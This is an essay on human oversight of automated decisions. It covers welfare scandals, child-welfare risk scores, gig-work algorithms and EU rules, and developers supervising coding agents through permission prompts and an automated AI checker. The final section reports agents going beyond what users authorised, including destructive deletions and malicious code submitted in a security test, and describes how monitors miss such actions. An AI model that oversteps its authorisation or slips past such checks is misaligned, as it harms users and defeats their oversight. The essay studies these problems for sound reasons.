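In *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) found that the benefits office had used nationality unlawfully in three ways. The office had kept records of Dutch applicants' second nationalities, used nationality in its risk model, and used it to search for organised fraud. The regulator judged the last two discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the finance minister over the risk model. The investigation had taken years, partly because the tax authority gave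 the regulator bad information. In 2017 the tax authority said that it held no data on second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In 2019 the head of the benefits office conceded that the first answer was incorrect and the second incomplete.

In December 2020 a Dutch parliamentary committee called the injustice to parents unprecedented, and the cabinet resigned the next month. The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 had received compensation. The State Secretary for Finance later disclosed that the risk scores had also reached teams investigating fraud and terrorist financing, which contradicted part of what the government had told parliament four months earlier.

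### Robodebt, where nobody checked

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government largely removed human reviewers. The software took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported while receiving welfare. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job, claimed benefits and truthfully reported no income. The software would assign her A$500 of income in every fortnight and calculate that she owed money.

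Staff used to look into such discrepancies before raising a debt. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years before. Amnesty International describes the result as the "indiscriminate issuance of erroneous debts" to people who were already vulnerable. The government conceded in 2019 that averaging alone was not a lawful basis for a debt.

No caseworker had deferred to the software, so automation bias among caseworkers cannot explain the failure. A reviewer would have caught the mistake by doing simple arithmetic with the student's payslips. But the Dutch case suggests that restoring human review helps only if reviewers are allowed to act on what they find.

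### A fault in Allegheny County's child-welfare scores

The best evidence that officials can correct a risk score comes from an accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, software began showing them a score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records, that estimated how likely a child was to be placed outside the home or to be the subject of another report. If the placement score reached 18, the software marked the call as a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

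Some of the scores were wrong because database queries had returned zeros in place of real information. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated them, so they had both the score the worker saw for each call and the score the worker should have seen. This let them compare calls with similar displayed scores, some correct and some not. If the workers had simply followed the displayed scores, they would have treated both groups alike. Researchers could not ethically set up such an experiment, because they would have to give workers false scores for real children.

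| Calls | Share investigated |
| --- | --- |
| All calls marked mandatory | 66% |
| Calls marked mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, which was too low | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, which was correct or too high | about 30% |

Workers were particularly good at noticing high-risk families whose scores were too low. They investigated calls that should have required investigation about equally often whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. The later investigations support their judgement. Among investigated calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, and for 15% of the rest.

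Workers took some account of the tool. Before its introduction, they investigated 58% of the calls it would have marked as mandatory to investigate. Afterwards they investigated 71% of such calls, while the overall share of calls they investigated stayed at around 45%.

The workers had heard or read what the caller reported, and they could open the records system, which still held the correct information. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. Bainbridge raised the same worry about deskilling in another setting.

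The workers could correct for the fault without noticing it, because someone who gives some weight to both the score and the caller's account will follow wrong scores less often than correct ones. Similarly, the doctors and students who listened to heart sounds outperformed a failing AI, though few of them remarked on its decline. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs. But workers might also have trusted that summary and stopped opening the original records.

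The study is less clear about whether overriding the score improved decisions overall. Workers did not investigate about a third of the calls marked mandatory. If the recalculated mark were always right, the break-even formula for a checker would imply that overriding this often did more harm than good unless roughly 40% of the marks were wrong. But the county never intended the score alone to decide whether to investigate. The score summarised a family's records, and a caller might have described something that made an investigation unnecessary. "Wrong" here also means only that the displayed score differed from the recalculated one, often by very little.

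Below the highest scores, workers showed little sign of correcting scores that were too high. They may have considered missing a child in danger worse than making an unnecessary visit. Or perhaps most of the large errors were scores that were too low, since the fault replaced real information with zeros.

### Following advice that fits a stereotype

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested deference more directly in experiments in the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Those told that the prediction came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it than those told that it came from a human expert.

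A second experiment varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. Again, it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. In a third experiment, with civil servants, they found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. They ran it shortly after the childcare scandal, which they suggest had made officials more alert to discrimination.

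These results do not rule out excessive deference to the algorithm. If participants deferred too much to the algorithm and the expert equally, the comparison would show no automation bias, even though they neglected the other evidence in both cases.

Selective adherence can also widen the relative disparity between groups that a biased model produces. Suppose a model wrongly flags 2% of Dutch applicants and 6% of foreign ones. If reviewers overturn 40% of the wrong flags against Dutch applicants but only 20% of those against foreign ones, the error rates after review are 1.2% and 4.8%. Review lowers both rates, but the foreign applicants' rate is now four times the Dutch applicants' rate, up from three times. An auditor who looked only at the average override rate would miss this. In Allegheny County, De-Arteaga and colleagues checked for such a pattern and found no sign that workers' willingness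 to follow the tool made racial disparities worse.

### Do explanations change reliance?

The Dutch officials did not know why the model had selected a family, so an obvious remedy is to explain the software's output. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested one kind of explanation on 48 Americans with no special expertise. Participants decided whether to grant parole to fictional candidates, whose criminal histories came from real court data. They made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI's recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of how biased the AI was against one ethnic group. The order varied between participants. The researchers invented the charts and the recommendations, and the recommendations were right half the time.

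Participants agreed with the AI in 58.9% of decisions without the chart and 56.6% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Someone who ignored the advice would agree with it 50% of the time, so the AI had some influence, but not much. The chart may still have had an effect that these averages don't show. Half the charts showed a strongly biased AI and half a fairly unbiased one, so a sensible participant might have relied on the AI less in the first case and more in the second, leaving the overall rate of agreement about the same.

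Daish and colleagues also report that the charts made people fairer. The average gap between a participant's accuracy on Black candidates and on white ones was 26.6 percentage points when they decided alone, 16.7 with the AI's advice, and 11.1 with the chart as well. But the number of decisions doubled at each step, and chance produces bigger gaps in small samples. An unbiased participant who was right 60% of the time, about the average here, would on average show a gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. Chance alone could therefore account for a fall of this size, although Daish and colleagues concluded from a simulation they ran beforehand that the unequal numbers did not matter. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that explanations reduce bias.

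Participants' decisions to deny parole were right more often with the chart (63%) than with the recommendation alone (53%), but their overall accuracy was about 60% in every condition. They also found the chart version harder to use.

### Why the call workers did better than the tax officials

Neither the call workers in Allegheny County nor the Dutch officials received explanations of the scores, so explanations do not account for the difference between the two cases. Both groups could also look beyond the score, but the call workers' other evidence was about the question they had to answer, whether a child might be in danger. A Dutch official's file could show that a signature was missing, but rarely whether the parent had meant to cheat.

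The call workers also had more discretion. They could decide that a high score did not matter in a particular case, whereas under the strict Dutch rules a small flaw led to a large debt. This is probably the most important difference, because a Dutch official with no automation bias would still have had to apply those rules.

Officials also need time to review cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers had time to inspect the records themselves. The Dutch authority saved time by presuming intent in cases above €3,000. The Polish job-centre advisers who seldom overrode their algorithm had heavy caseloads.

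Disagreeing with the algorithm had a drawback in both places. A call worker had to persuade a supervisor before dropping a case marked as mandatory, yet a third of these cases were dropped, so a moderate obstacle does not stop people from overriding a machine. The Dutch authority, by contrast, lost money it was counting on whenever an official cleared a parent.

These conclusions come from comparing agencies that differ in many other ways, and nobody has varied these conditions one at a time in a working office. More discretion would also carry a risk. Dutch officials had enough discretion to search for fraud by nationality, and they used it against thousands of people. An agency that lets its staff depart from a score should therefore record which families benefit from those departures.

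## Drivers and warehouse workers managed by software

The hotline workers in Allegheny County could overrule a score about somebody else, but delivery drivers and warehouse workers are usually the ones being scored. Their scores can affect what they do next, what they earn and whether they keep their jobs. About 43 million people in the European Union work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, an article by Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) of the campaign group Human Rights Watch.

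Employers have always directed, evaluated and disciplined workers. *Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020), a review of research on algorithmic management, finds that employers use software to do each in two ways.

| | What the software does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restricting | Limits what workers can see or do | Uber hides a passenger's destination until the driver accepts |
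| Recommending | Steers workers towards a choice | Uber alerts drivers to areas where fares may rise |
| Recording | Logs behaviour in detail | A scanner tracks a warehouse worker's delays |
| Rating | Turns the records and customers' opinions into scores | Passengers rate drivers |
| Replacing | Removes workers with poor scores | Uber deactivates a driver's account |
| Rewarding | Favours workers with good scores | A firm offers its best-rated contractors more projects |

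Assembly lines also set the pace of work, and managers have long kept records, but software can record far more and respond immediately, without showing the reasons for its decisions. A scanner can report a slow hour before it is over, whereas a manager might raise a slow week months later in an appraisal.

### A shift in a warehouse

Amazon's software stored goods wherever there was space, not necessarily near similar items, so workers could not learn where things were and had to follow the system's directions. Kellogg and colleagues cite research that found workers had no way to find items when the software broke down. Unlike Bainbridge's operators, who lost their skills through lack of practice, these workers never had a chance to learn the skill.

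At another large warehouse, a handheld scanner recorded when workers were late or searched a bin that did not contain the right item. The software combined these records into a score and alerted a manager to redirect workers whose scores were consistently low. In 2023, the French data protection regulator described a similar system at Amazon's French warehouses. The system logged "idle time" when a scanner was inactive for ten minutes or more, and also recorded shorter gaps.

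Suppose a worker has to collect 100 items an hour and loses six minutes looking for an item that someone else put in the wrong place. To meet the target, she has to collect items at a rate of 111 an hour for the other 54 minutes. She can't change her score, and her manager, who may be able to disregard it, may not know about the misplaced item.

Software can also start the disciplinary process. In a 2018 letter to the US labour board about a Baltimore warehouse, an Amazon lawyer wrote that the company's system generated warnings and dismissals for low productivity without input from supervisors. Amazon said supervisors could override it. They were therefore on the loop, so a worker's job could depend on whether a supervisor asked her what had happened.

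Employers have a strong financial reason to measure short delays. The delivery company UPS calculated that saving one minute per driver per day would be worth almost $15 million a year.

### A shift for a ride-hailing driver

A ride-hailing driver can in principle refuse any trip. In the studies that Kellogg and colleagues reviewed, Uber's drivers had to accept a trip before they knew where it went, so they could not easily judge whether it would pay. The app often offered the next trip before the current one had ended. Drivers could pause this feature, but it restarted when they logged back in and accepted another ride. Uber also raised fares in busy areas to attract drivers, but drivers found that the higher fares were erratic and sometimes disappeared.

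Uber tracked how many trips each driver declined or cancelled, and passengers rated the driver after each trip. Ride-hailing platforms could immediately deactivate drivers whose average rating or acceptance rate was too low, which made drivers much less free to refuse trips. Drivers in about a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch that they had accepted rides they considered unsafe because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. This is an example of being unable to refuse, the last of the three failings in the cog argument. It is not automation bias, because the drivers had noticed the danger and did not trust the app's judgement over their own.

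### The Uber and Ola rulings

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three linked cases that drivers from Britain and Portugal had brought against Uber and its competitor Ola. The drivers wanted to know how software had made decisions about them. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have serious effects, and people are entitled to an explanation of such decisions. The cases therefore depended largely on whether a person had been involved in the decisions.

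In one case, Uber had closed drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It told the courts that its software only flagged suspicious activity, which staff in Kraków then investigated. Two of them had to agree before Uber closed an account, it said. The lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court did not. WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, notes that Uber had no personal contact with the drivers. The appeal court found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who worked on the drivers' side.

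A second reviewer adds little if both reviewers see only what the software flagged, as Skitka found with two-person crews. The driver might be able to explain a detour that looks suspicious, but neither the software nor the reviewers could explain it without asking the driver.

The main dispute with Ola was about automated decisions on pay and work. The lower court had already found in 2021 that software alone imposed some of Ola's wage penalties. According to the UK Human Rights Blog (2021), the drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, said he knew of no earlier ruling that workers were subject to automated decisions in this legal sense.

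The appeal court gave drivers a right to information but did not give them their jobs back. According to the drivers' union ADCU, Uber had to disclose the factors behind its decisions and their general weight. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, says Uber could not refuse by citing trade secrets. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a legal commentary, reports that three drivers won on their requests for information, while a fourth had not sufficiently shown that Uber was wrong to refuse.

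Uber then failed to give two of the drivers what the court had ordered. In October 2023, a lower court ordered Uber to pay them €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to *Uber fined after 'robo-firing' drivers* (Faragher, 2023).

A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million for automated decisions between 2018 and 2022. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber's software could suspend drivers automatically for suspected fraud or low ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. Only Meta has received a larger fine under EU privacy law (Stanciuc, *Uber fined 825 million euros over automated suspensions*, 2026). Uber said it would appeal.

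### What the Platform Work Directive requires

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, goes further than the Amsterdam rulings. It requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that is equally harmful. It also requires platforms to do the following:

- Employ enough people to oversee the software, with the competence, training and authority to override it, and protect them from punishment for doing this job.
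- Evaluate how automated decisions affect workers at least every two years, with the involvement of workers' representatives.
- Tell workers which main factors the software considers, how much weight it gives them, and what can lead to a suspension.
- Give written reasons for a suspension no later than the day it takes effect, and answer a request for review within two weeks.
- Correct a decision that infringed a worker's rights, or pay compensation if they can't.

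The protection from punishment matters because the authority to override has little effect if a manager discourages its use, as happened in some Polish job centres. The rules on software also cover self-employed people. This matters for Uber's drivers because, according to Eurofound, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected a union's claim in January 2026 that they should all count as employees.

The directive has gaps, however. The people who oversee the software and those who explain its decisions to workers must have competence and authority, but the directive requires only that "a human being" decide suspensions. A company might try to comply by having an employee approve each suspension in a few seconds, although the Amsterdam ruling suggests that courts would object. The right to a review also excludes people who count as "business users" under another EU law, a group that may include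 some self-employed drivers. Software can still assign trips and set pay without a person approving each decision.

A competent check on suspensions could still prevent many mistakes. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing. If 45% of proposed deactivations are wrong, the checker from the simulator section, who catches 40% of errors and overturns 1% of correct decisions, would reduce the error rate to about 28%. The true initial error rate could be higher or lower than 45%, because the survey counted people instead of deactivations and some innocent drivers may never have been cleared.

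### Four countries met the deadline

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, while Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic already met parts of the directive.

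Eurofound (2026) reports that Germany had published no draft bill by late September, when its upper house, the Bundesrat, asked the government for one. Part of the German debate is about food delivery companies that use subcontractors. A rider might take instructions from one company's app while legally employed by another, which makes it harder to establish who is responsible for a decision. The directive requires equal protection for these riders, but Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, favour banning subcontracted labour in food delivery.

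The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries that miss such deadlines. Unions also warn that some countries plan to weaken existing protections (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). The directive bars countries from using it to justify weakening those protections.

### How workers resist

Kellogg and colleagues call workers' resistance "algoactivism", which ranges from individual workarounds to organising and lawsuits. At one telecommunications company, software told salespeople which customers to approach but not why. The salespeople earned commission and often disagreed with the software's choices, so they only pretended to follow them. The company eventually fired many of them. We don't know whether the software or the salespeople chose better customers, but the salespeople had not become passive.

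On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online tasks, clients could rate workers but not the other way around. Workers therefore used a separate site, Turkopticon, to review clients and warn each other about those who refused to pay.

Software can make collective action harder by penalising workers who take part. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against Deliveroo because its system gave riders less access to shifts if they had missed work, even because of illness or a strike. A rider who joined a strike could therefore lose future income as well as that day's pay. The directive requires platforms to give workers a private way to contact each other and bars platforms from monitoring it.

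### What workers and managers report

Software can make work safer and services faster. Uber used data on braking and acceleration to suggest when drivers might need a rest. Crisis Text Line, a charity that connects people in crisis with volunteer counsellors, used software to decide which messages were most urgent. The charity found that the word "ibuprofen" was 16 times more likely than "suicide" to predict a need for emergency help. The average response time for people at high risk fell from 120 seconds to 39.

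Managers also see benefits. MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026) describes an OECD survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in countries including France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Japan. Many thought that algorithmic management improved their decisions and their job satisfaction. But they also worried that it was unclear who was accountable for the software's decisions, that its logic was hard to follow, and that it did not adequately protect workers' health. We can learn little from their answers about how the people they manage feel.

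In a survey cited by Simet and Bacciarelli, about 1,000 delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux reported earning under €4 an hour after expenses, roughly a third of the minimum wage. Over half said that at least once in the previous year they could not afford to eat properly all day. This does not establish that software caused their low pay, because most delivery platforms in France treat workers as self-employed, and a human dispatcher could pay self-employed people just as badly.

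### AI agents that hire people

On platforms such as Uber, a company decides what work the software will manage, but an AI agent can also decide that a task needs a person. The startup RentAHuman lets agents book people for tasks such as photographing a school building, putting up signs on a campus or visiting a restaurant to report on the food.

Bhatt argues in *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World* that people move from "in the loop" to "on call" when AI agents recruit them to make observations. A clinician who approves a treatment plan exercises authority, but one who only checks a patient for fever at an AI's request is "functioning as a thermometer". Bhatt also worries that developers will have agents ask people to approve decisions as a way to avoid liability, and wants developers to remain accountable in those cases.

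Being managed by software is in many ways like ordinary employment. Many employees carry out one small part of a plan they did not make, and couriers already take instructions from software. A photographer who spends ten minutes on a job for a software agent may have at least as much control as a courier, and might find it easier to turn down the next job.

The clearer difference is that perhaps nobody knows what the agent has asked for. Uber's drivers could take a company to court and demand its reasons. If an agent hires someone to photograph a building, its user may have set only a broad goal and not know that it hired anyone, and the developer may know even less about the task. The arrangement fails the tracing condition unless the user or the developer is in a position to understand both what the agent might ask people to do and that they would have to answer for it.

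A marketplace of this kind in the EU could fall under the Platform Work Directive if it organises paid work and uses automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. But the directive places its duties on the platform, while the AI agent giving the instructions may belong to a customer. Bhatt proposes that workers should know when an AI agent is directing them, receive a minimum rate of pay, and be able to refuse unsafe or intrusive tasks.

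Agents also use the labor of people their users haven't hired. One user's agent reportedly called more than 80 restaurants to ask about ingredients. The employees who answered were doing unpaid work for a stranger, although a person could have made the same calls. Bhatt suggests limiting how many requests an agent can make each hour. That would restrain a single agent, but 200 agents could each call the same restaurant once without exceeding their limits, and the staff would still have to answer 200 calls.

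## Developers approving the commands of AI coding agents

Coding agents such as Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, edit a project's files and run commands on the developer's computer. Before many of these steps, the agent shows a permission prompt and proceeds only if the developer agrees. The developer is a human in the loop who can refuse with one click, which makes coding agents a good case for studying how people use that power.

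### What a permission prompt shows

A typical prompt shows one command for the developer to allow or refuse. Until 2026, Claude Code's default setting required approval for every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Prompts accumulate because an agent breaks a task into many small steps. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions, in which each user instruction led to about ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. A typical session had about four instructions, or around 40 actions, though some actions, such as reading a file, need no approval.

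Each prompt also contains little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, which some people do to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. A developer could read the script first, but at a minute each, doing this for 100 commands would take an hour and 40 minutes.

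Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a Data & Society report, that overseeing an agent requires knowing what it can and can't do, seeing what it is doing, controlling how it works, and intervening in time. They find that companies concentrate on intervention and neglect knowledge and observation, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work. A complete record is not such an account. In one system they describe, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words, to identify the westernmost and easternmost birthplaces of US presidents.

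### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of permission prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, but approving it did no damage. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which an AI model decides whether the agent may go ahead.

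The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automated check blocked 89%. Anthropic's figures are enough to work out how often the two agreed:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both a tester and the automated check would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), about half a percentage point more than the check alone. Testers caught 15% of the commands that the check blocked but 5% of those it missed, so some commands were probably harder for both to detect. Skitka's two-person crews gained little from the second person for a similar reason.

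The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, which resembles the drop in detection in the flight simulators when reliability was steady. But fatigue can't explain most of the mistakes, because even fresh testers approved about five dangerous commands out of six. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking through them faster from the start.

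Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own projects, and developers might read commands more carefully when their own database is at risk. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused safe commands, so we can't calculate the full effect of their review.

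### Commands and plans

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use. This rate is weak evidence of inattention, because most commands are probably safe. Many users also arrange not to see the prompts, which is a stronger sign of inattention. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

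Claude Code can describe what it intends to do before it starts, and users reject 39% of these plans, 13 times the rate for commands. Some of the difference may have nothing to do with attention, since plans may need changing more often than commands, and users may reject a plan just to ask for a revision. But plans are also easier to judge, because they are in ordinary language and concern what the developer wants, which the developer knows better than the agent. The Allegheny County hotline workers had a similar advantage over their risk scores because they had heard or read what the caller reported.

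The sessions in Anthropic's June study fit this explanation. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and about 20% of the decisions about how to do it, as judged by an AI model that read the sessions. Developers therefore control mostly the task and the general approach.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers set limits in advance, drafted plans with the agent and reviewed the finished code, but they rarely watched the agent at work. Several treated the plan as an accurate description of what the agent then did.

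Someone who approves an agent's sensible plan and checks the final numbers can still miss an error in the steps between. Passi and Singh describe a biology lab that asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The lab normally averages each fly's speed and then averages across the flies, but the agent used one fly's data to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range, and the researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

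Developers who review code carefully do not always review commands carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code often approved at least one type of action without close review. Commands arguably need closer review than code, because they take effect at once, while code can be checked again before release. Most respondents were very or extremely worried about leaked data and unsafe commands, but those who worried more did not consistently approve actions more carefully. For six of the seven types of action, developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving without close review more often than other developers did. Warning developers about the risks therefore seems unlikely to solve the problem.

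### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

A developer who stops approving each step can still watch the agent and interrupt it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users do more of this as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. But new users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted in about 9%. (A turn is the work the agent does before it stops or the user steps in.)

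Anthropic interprets this as users changing strategy, from being in the loop to being on the loop. The company concludes that rules requiring a person to approve every action would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer.

The increase in interruptions suggests that experienced users still supervise the agent. But it may overstate how closely they watch, because someone who approves each step can correct the agent at the next prompt and has less need to interrupt. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

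Experienced users' turns may also be longer. In the June study, the agent took about 5 actions per instruction when the user was a novice at the task and about 12 when the user was an expert. If turns grew in the same proportion as people gained experience with Claude Code, interruptions would have fallen from 1 to 0.75 per 100 actions. This is only an illustration, because expertise at a task is not the same as experience with the tool, but it shows that more interruptions per turn need not mean closer supervision.

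Users made many interruptions for reasons other than catching a dangerous action. In about a third of interruptions, they supplied missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Researchers would need to plant errors in experienced users' work to learn how many these users catch by interrupting the agent.

### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

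Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". A user has to supervise the agent while doing their own work. The agent produces more material than they can read, and repeated prompts tire them. Their skills also fade, as Bainbridge argued about plant operators.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. AI companies commonly use people's approval to train and evaluate their systems. If tired users approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim, training could produce more such plans, which would discourage scrutiny further. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, so software should not treat them as evidence of what the user wants.

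The argument combines short-term fatigue with long-term loss of skill, and the evidence is stronger for fatigue. The tester experiment supports fatigue within a session, which a break might cure. Loss of skill comes from having the agent do the work, whether or not anyone oversees it. The evidence for skill loss is inconclusive and comes mostly from other tasks, such as colonoscopy. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential problem and do not measure it.

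Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent needs the user to authorise actions and keep track of a plan already under way. This distinction is fair, but experienced users have already adapted in one way, by giving up step-by-step approval. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will be enough. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but point out that users rarely study explanations in detail and may trust a system too much because it offers them.

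They propose six groups of remedies:

| Remedy | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Friction at important moments | Users record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation |
| Better-chosen decisions | The agent finishes a unit of work and presents all of it for review |
| Monitoring the quality of oversight | Planted errors reveal whether the reviewer still catches them |
| Training and exercises | Users regularly do the task without AI |
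| Workload and scheduling | Reviewers take breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Role design | The reviewer does not benefit from approving the output |

Choosing more carefully which decisions people review looks the most promising, because the high rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage more with larger units of work. Recording their own view first did not protect the doctors who listened to heart sounds, and developers could not do it for hundreds of commands a day. Planting errors, as Anthropic did in its experiment, would at least show an employer whether developers check the commands they approve, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to evaluate staff. Separating roles is difficult when a developer works alone and wants the task finished.

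People can still catch harmful work when they review a contribution as a whole. In July 2026, a human maintainer of a public software project rejected malicious code that an agent had submitted during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

### One machine checking another

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. The company behind Cursor, a competing coding tool, has built a similar automated reviewer. Gomes and McPeak give approval fatigue as one reason in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*.

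Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which Claude Code edits files inside the project without a check, because the developer can review the edits later. For riskier actions, a separate AI model reads the developer's messages and the agent's commands and decides whether the developer authorised the action. If the model blocks a command, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer for approval.

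Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks of properties that require no judgement, as a supplement to human review. Auto mode instead replaces human review of individual commands, including some that require judgement. In an early test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action, which the user could easily have confirmed or denied. A request to clean up some work, for instance, does not necessarily authorise deleting it permanently.

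This suggests using the check to choose which commands developers review. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and the check blocks 89% of dangerous commands and 0.4% of safe ones, the rate Anthropic found in its employees' sessions with an earlier version. Out of 10,000 commands, it would block about 9 of the 10 dangerous ones and 40 safe ones. A developer who reviewed only the blocked commands would see 49 prompts instead of 10,000, and almost one in five would be dangerous, which would give them a much better reason to read each one. However, they would never see the dangerous command that the check allowed.

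Blocking 40 safe commands to stop 9 dangerous ones increases the total number of errors, but a wrongly blocked command usually requires only one more attempt, whereas a dangerous command that runs might destroy a database. At the testers' average rate, human review would stop only one or two of the ten dangerous commands.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode.

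Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the check is better than constant prompts but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims and would prefer to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. Such a limit works even when both the person and the automated check make a mistake.

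For routine commands, the automated check probably protects better than the approval clicks it replaces, though Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Better protection does not necessarily mean more human control. Developers are giving up a power that many of them hardly used, and they gain control only if they redirect the attention they save to plans, limits and results. The volume of code to review gives some reason to doubt that they will. Among business customers that adopted auto mode, its users complete about 25% more pull requests (sets of proposed code changes). If total review time stays the same, each pull request gets 20% less of it.

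Automating approval also changes where responsibility lies. A developer who approves a command has at least had the chance to read it, whereas the automated check relies on a model that Anthropic designed to make decisions about an agent that Anthropic also designed. If responsibility should match the ability to control a system, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose, the company should accept more responsibility for what the check misses. The check also screens only for dangerous or unauthorised actions, so the agent is free to make judgement calls that have no right answer.

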